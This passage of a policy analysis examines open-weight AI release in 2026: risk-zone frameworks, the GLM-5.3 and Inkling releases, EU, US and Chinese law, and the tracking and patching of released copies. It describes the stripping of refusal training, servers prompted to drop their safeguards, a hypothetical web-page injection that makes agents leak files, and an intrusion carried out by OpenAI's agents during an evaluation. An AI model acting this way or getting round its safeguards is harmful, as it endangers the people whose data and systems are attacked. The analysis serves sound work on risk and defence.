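Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight models need lower capability thresholds than hosted ones. If a host's filters and account checks stop 90 per cent of misuse attempts, ten times as many would get through to the same model once its weights were public. People who would not risk using a traceable account may also try. To keep the danger the same, the developer would have to release a less capable model.

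The assessment puts a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protections | Restrict or stage access |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, meaning an unacceptable outcome | Suspend or postpone release |

Developers should repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, post-training, architecture, tool use or form of release. Under this rule, Z.ai could not have relied on GLM-5.2's results for GLM-5.3, even though the two share a base model.

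The framework gives no numerical cut-offs. Its red lines come from a companion document by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, and developers apply them through a "holistic judgment". Two developers could therefore run the same tests on the same model and put it in different zones. Three of the eight contributors work at Z.ai, which has an interest in how much freedom the framework gives it to release models. The framework would constrain developers more if they had to state before testing which scores would move a model from one zone to another.

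The framework also sets the amount of testing by comparing a model with the most capable closed models. Models that exceed them get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while those well below them need only simplified evaluation. A model could therefore get only simplified evaluation even if it were far more dangerous than anything else an attacker can download. Comparing each model with the best open model as well would prevent this.

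### Three release decisions

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a month later. All three companies tested their models before release, but they differed in what they let outsiders see.

| | gpt-oss | Inkling | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests | Malicious fine-tuning for biology and cyber attacks | Internal safety tests, and fine-tuning to remove refusals | Safety evaluation during the delay; contents not published |
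| Outsiders' role | SecureBio helped test biology; METR and others reviewed the method | Four organisations tested the model | Selected security partners used it in controlled settings |
| Published | Scores, comparisons and part of the outside criticism | Conclusions, and some refusal scores | Cyber capability scores, but no safety results on the model's page |
| What would have stopped release | Presumably a "High" rating, with undisclosed thresholds | Not stated | Not stated |

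OpenAI published the most evidence that readers can check. Its results also show why a developer that reports a marginal risk should state how large an increase it would accept. Zhang says OpenAI's study found that gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, while OpenAI cited the study as a reason to release the weights. Both descriptions fit a small increase in risk, but OpenAI published no limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how large an increase would have been too much.

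Thinking Machines tested a wider range of harms. Its internal tests covered dangerous knowledge, misuse by agents, and harmful prompts in 17 languages with text, images and audio. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested dangerous scientific and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ease of customisation or its handling of images and sound could make harmful skills easier to use. The company judged that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk because customers already had comparable or stronger open models.

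That reasoning is sound for a model behind the frontier if the comparison was accurate, but it also lets risk build up over many releases. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier, and has promised a more detailed framework with stop conditions.

GLM-5.3 was a harder case because it was ahead of other open models in cyber capability. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia AI later wrote its framework with Z.ai, so the researcher was not a wholly detached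 observer.

*GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, an article on the Italian site noze, dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days before the deadline Z.ai had announced. Z.ai set that deadline before it knew what the evaluation would find, which suggests that it expected to go ahead, though it could still have postponed the release. It has set no date for releasing GLM-5.4's weights, so a bad result could more easily affect that decision.

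Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training comes with the weights, and Anthropic later removed most of its effect.

The delay may have been more useful to defenders. According to Axios, Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But eleven days is a short time to write and distribute patches for that many flaws, and Z.ai has not shown how many were fixed before it released the weights.

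Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but do not assign it to a zone. Vetted access and monitoring can make a yellow-zone model tolerable, but they stop working once anyone can download the weights. Full release is then justified only if the model has moved to the green zone, where the risk from altered versions must be broadly acceptable. Given what an altered GLM-5.3 can do, Z.ai would have to argue that defenders gain enough to make up for the danger.

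Thinking Machines proposes a staged release in which a developer could start with a small group of defenders, then open a monitored service to the public, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. An intermediate stage is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers adapt the model while the weights stay with the developer. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, but the idea has merit regardless, because the developer can observe how people modify the model and still revoke their access.

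### The dispute over open release

UK AISI, quoted by The Decoder, says open-weight models pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", which has to be balanced against the benefits to users, such as having a model that no provider can change or shut down. Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States regard restricting frontier releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to do so.

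Developers of open models argue that defenders need these models. Z.ai said that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July attack is good evidence that an open model can be valuable in an emergency, but it doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers overall. A commercial provider could also have helped by giving verified defenders fuller access to its models.

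The broadest statement of support for open weights is the open letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. It compares open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. NVIDIA's copy lists 25 original signatories, including Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed by 2 August. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a US ban or limits on open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined but Anthropic did not.

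The signatories argue that closed models can also be breached or misused, and can fail in ways outsiders don't notice. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports this argument. It is a reason not to rely only on closed models, but it doesn't show that any particular set of weights is safe to publish. The comparison with software is also imperfect, because reading weights doesn't reveal dangerous skills the way reading source code can reveal bugs. Many signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run them, and Microsoft hosts them for its customers.

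OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more worried about cyber capability. In a post on 17 August that linked to GLM-5.3's launch page, he warned that open models with leading or near-leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but it also publishes open weights and signed the letter. Its position is consistent if it supports open release in general but opposes it for models above some level of cyber skill. Brockman's argument would be easier to assess if OpenAI specified that level.

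Kimi K3 completed no exploits on ExploitBench, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests on that basis that the alarm may exceed the threat. But GLM-5.3 later completed exploits in Anthropic's tests, so K3's failure was a poor guide to what the next open model could do.

Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, answers that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities and that people can fix the ones they can see. Princen is right that publication removes controls, which makes the same model easier to misuse. Whether society is worse off depends on how much defenders gain. Zhang cites early polling in which experts tended to expect attackers to benefit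 more in the short term. A defender has to protect against every flaw because an attacker needs only one. Data on how quickly organisations patch the flaws that models find would be better evidence than polls.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes a way to get more open-weight releases from US laboratories. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats. In return for this protection, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute is responding to the lead held by China, whose open models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones.

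An independent evaluator would improve on all three decisions described above, in which the developer judged its own results. However, a laboratory that risks losing its legal protection will press the evaluator to approve its model on schedule. The institute itself believes only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. Laboratories could start by releasing older models that are no more dangerous than the best existing open ones. These would add little risk, but they might not win many users from newer Chinese models.

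### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, the most detailed of the laws that apply to these releases, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, but exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from much of the documentation. Developers of exempt models must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. To qualify for the exemption, the licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model, so GLM-5.3 may not qualify because of its security review for very large hosts.

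The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Developers of these models have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing one.

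Inkling is just over the threshold by the 6ND estimate of training compute. Kimi K3 would reach it after training on 16 trillion tokens, far fewer than Z.ai used for GLM-5. If GLM-5.3 inherited GLM-5's base, its post-training would have had to use almost half as much compute as training the base did to trigger the presumption. Compute is a weak proxy for danger here because GLM-5.3's cyber skill came largely from post-training.

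Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model can also become its legal provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that retrains GLM-5.3 for a new product may therefore take on duties of its own. The rule is much harder to apply to an anonymous user who removes the model's refusals and uploads the result. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but after an open release this can only stop the provider from distributing it further.

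California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish how they manage serious risks. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about nine times the number estimated for Inkling. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly required transparency about these risks rather than specific technical measures. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they approach the abilities of closed ones.

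China's 2023 measures on generative AI bind companies that offer services to the public in China, so they apply more directly to Z.ai's hosted chatbot than to weights downloaded abroad. For open weights, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users about the risks. This guidance is advisory and lets the developer decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish.

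## What can be observed and corrected after release

A developer cannot see who runs its published weights, but outsiders can track some copies through public repositories, internet scans and reports from security companies. These methods work best on copies that people share or leave exposed, and mostly miss those run privately.

### Downloads and altered copies

Casper and colleagues' figure of over three million monthly downloads for gpt-oss-120b may be well out of date. Their paper came out in March 2026, and its other download statistics date from October 2025.

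Download counts are also a poor measure of use. A server can add to the count every time it starts and fetches the weights, while Revolut's 2,000 engineers could all work from one download. Some people use open models through products built with them, without downloading anything. According to Cybernews, SAP has put open models into products such as its internal consulting assistant.

Many people who alter a model upload the result, so public repositories also give some idea of how many variants exist. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and 8,164 repackaged copies of such models, compressed to run on ordinary computers. Excluding these copies, about 89 new models appeared each month until a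 tool automated the removal of safeguards in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

These counts are rough because the company searched mainly by keyword, which can miss a model with a neutral name, and had GPT-5 classify the results without checking its accuracy. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and found 11,598 such models a year earlier. Those models averaged 15,461 downloads, but only about 8 per cent had more than 10,000, so a few popular models account for most of the downloads.

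### Logs, scans and fingerprints

A company that hosts an open-weight model can see much more than the operator of a repository can. Its logs can show who sent a request, what the model answered, and whether the same account has sent a thousand similar requests. But each host sees only its own customers' requests, and some hosts promise not to keep that data. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers also look at misuse of comparable closed models for clues about what people do with open ones. This could miss the worst cases, because attackers may switch to an open model for the requests that a closed model refuses.

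Internet scans can find some self-hosted models. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, requires no password by default, so anyone can use a server whose owner has connected it to the internet without protection. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned for such servers daily from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses in total, about a quarter of which appeared on just one day, and 16,059 on the last day. The total probably overstates the number of machines, since a machine's address can change.

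The scan also missed servers because it checked only the port, or numbered channel, that Ollama normally uses. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports that over 25 per cent of the servers it found were on other ports. If the same was true on the last day of Xu and colleagues' scan, more than 21,000 servers were exposed. Neither scan covers servers behind a firewall, where a careful company would put them. The gpt-oss family appeared in Xu and colleagues' data about 1,600 times a day after its release, a tiny number for models with millions of monthly downloads.

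*Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and Censys, found that 48 per cent of the 175,108 exposed servers it observed over 293 days reported support for tool calls. The share running agents is probably lower, because a model can support tool calls without being connected to any tools. Of the formats recorded, compressed and uncompressed, 72 per cent were 4-bit, a lower precision than the 8 bits at which CAISI tested GLM-5.2. At least 201 servers had a standard prompt instructing the model to drop its safeguards. The researchers could not determine the type of network for up to 19 per cent of servers, so investigators may not know whom to contact.

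Developers can also try to make copies recognisable. Some watermarks subtly change which words a model picks, but a user can switch off the code that does this. Others are built into the weights, for instance as an unusual response to a secret prompt. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as quantisation and fine-tuning can make text watermarks undetectable. Some watermarks in the weights survive such changes better, but distillation can still defeat them.

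Researchers who have the weights of two models can test whether one descends from the other, even without a watermark. Testing one pair takes little compute, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about 2 million models on Hugging Face, and comparing each with just one base model would take about 2 million tests. Existing methods also work less well on models merged from several parents. Most need the weights, which a company secretly using an open model in its product would not provide.

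### Attackers and defenders in the field

Security companies have caught attackers using other people's Ollama servers, where the server's owner pays for the computing and there is no customer account to ban. Sysdig observed one attacker using an exposed server as the reasoning engine of an automated attack tool, on 12 June 2026 according to Cyber Security News. The tool was designed to find weaknesses, write exploits and attempt break-ins, but The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 8.29.26* (2026) notes that it was still under development. In March, Zenity Labs recorded someone connecting an Ollama server to a kit of more than 150 offensive security tools. Its sensors also blocked an attempt to use a model against a real target.

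These cases confirm that attackers are trying to build agents on self-hosted models, but they do not show how often the agents succeed. The source is also narrow. Records of exposed servers would not include someone who ran GLM-5.3 on rented machines, and a victim might see the attack without learning which model was used.

Code on GitHub is weaker evidence. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications there that used or recommended models without safeguards, and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious. The classification describes the applications' purpose and does not show that anyone has used them in an attack.

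After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, people could easily have blamed the wrong kind of model. On 16 July, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know whether the attacker's agents ran on a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had been involved, during an evaluation. The attack therefore doesn't count as misuse of open weights.

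Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion is well documented, though some accounts suggest a broader role. The company's monitoring system flagged the intrusion using a language model that sorts security alerts, but the disclosure does not name that model. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, because commercial providers' safeguards had blocked requests that contained real attack commands. This helped them reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys, without sending any of the data outside the company.

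Fortune (2026) says Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, but the disclosure does not support this. Hugging Face's claim that the analysis took hours instead of days is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. The disclosure only documents GLM-5.2 being used to work out what the attacker had done, so the episode is better evidence that the model can help investigate attacks than that it can help prevent them.

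### Correcting a model without a recall

The developer can release a corrected version, repositories can take down the faulty one, hosts can stop serving it, and operators can add defences around their own copies.

Suppose a developer releases a base model in March. In June, a researcher finds that a certain phrase on a web page makes agents built on the model send private files to a stranger. The developer trains a corrected version within a week. The table shows who then has to act.

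| Copy | Who must act | What could prevent the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's hosted service | The developer switches to the new weights | Little |
| Another company's service | The host tests and installs the new weights | Customers may want the old version kept |
| Quantised copy | Its maker converts the new weights, and users download the result | The maker may have moved on |
| Fine-tuned variant | Its maker repeats the fine-tuning on the corrected base | The training data or budget may be gone |
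| Agent inside a company | The operator installs the new model and repeats its tests | Existing prompts may work less well |
| Forgotten server | The owner updates or disconnects it | Nobody may know who the owner is |

A fix to the original model sometimes has to pass through several people to reach a copy. If a company runs a quantised copy of a fine-tuned variant, the variant's maker, the person who quantised it and the company must all act. If each has an 80 per cent chance of acting, the copy gets fixed about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). If each has a 50 per cent chance, it gets fixed about 13 per cent of the time. Many makers may never come back to their models. In 10a Labs' data on models without safeguards, 61 per cent of makers had published just one.

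The best available data on updating concerns Ollama itself, not the models it runs. Xu and colleagues studied five security flaws for which Ollama had published fixes. Between 0.43 and 2.90 per cent of the addresses running a vulnerable version had upgraded by the end of the study. For one flaw, the share of servers without the fix fell from 55 to 24 per cent in seven months, mostly because old addresses disappeared and new ones appeared with newer software.

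Some of the machines that disappeared may have been upgraded and changed address, and owners who leave a server exposed are probably less careful than most. But adopting a new model is harder than installing a routine software update, because the new model may behave differently in ways that break an agent. Most copies of a faulty model probably won't be fixed within a few months.

Warning everyone also tells attackers about the flaw while most copies still have it. In the example, the developer could first alert the largest hosts and the makers of the most popular variants, then publish the details after a short delay. Ten cloud and hosting providers accounted for 47 per cent of Xu and colleagues' observations, which makes this approach more practical because those companies could reach the owners of many exposed servers.

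Taking down a few accounts would also affect many downloads, because three accounts had published 52 per cent of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies remain in circulation. Tse and colleagues accept that if a released model turns out to be too dangerous, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem.

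Operators can act without waiting for new weights. In the example, they could filter out the phrase or stop the agent from sending files without approval. After the July intrusion, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommended isolating systems that execute code, limiting what each account can do and using credentials that soon expire. Such measures protect an operator from its own agent and from outside attackers. They cannot correct a model that someone else is using to attack, so potential victims have to fix the weaknesses it would exploit.

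### Why old evaluations go out of date

An evaluation measures what a model can do with the tools, harnesses and training data available at the time, and the same weights can become more capable as these improve. Casper and colleagues say that the untapped capabilities of open-weight models are poorly understood.

New training data can greatly improve a model after its release. Training on Orchard's trajectories, which came from newer models, nearly tripled the SWE-bench Verified score of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a 2025 release. An evaluator who tested only the original version would have greatly underestimated what the weights could do a year later.

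Tools can also raise scores without any training. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares models with and without tools on questions about medical evidence. All four open-weight models improved with tools, and GLM-5.2 improved most, gaining 0.171 on a measure of factual accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Much of the improvement came from finding the published answers online. This would help a user who needed an answer, but the higher scores are weak evidence that tools made the models better at drawing their own conclusions.

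Stronger models can also help weaker ones by writing their instructions. In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) had a leading model maintain written instructions for agents that build scientific workflows. They gave it the open-weight models' repeated failures, and it revised the instructions in response. In repeated trials, the best open-weight model scored 0.76 and Claude scored 0.82. These scores do not show how much the revisions contributed, but the method could keep improving an old model as long as better ones are available to write its instructions.

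An agent may even improve its own setup. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) proposes a way to measure this while the weights stay fixed. After each round of practice, the agent reviews its results and updates a stored collection of programs, strategies and notes. The researchers then test it on tasks it has not practised. If the score rises, the improvement must come from the collection, because nothing else has changed.

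Newer software does not always improve results. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested how well closed models could reuse neuroscience data. Revising the prompts after earlier failures improved results significantly, but switching to another harness made no significant difference for Claude Opus and made the GPT model's results worse.

None of these studies runs an old open-weight model in both a harness from the time of its release and a much later one, and no such comparison appears to have been published. Orchard-Claw gained 14 points from a stronger harness, but both harnesses were current at the time. A direct test could run gpt-oss-120b on the same private tasks in a typical harness from August 2025 and in the best one from late 2026, with equal token budgets. Repeating the test with several older models would show whether the gain is consistent enough for evaluators to account for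 it before release.
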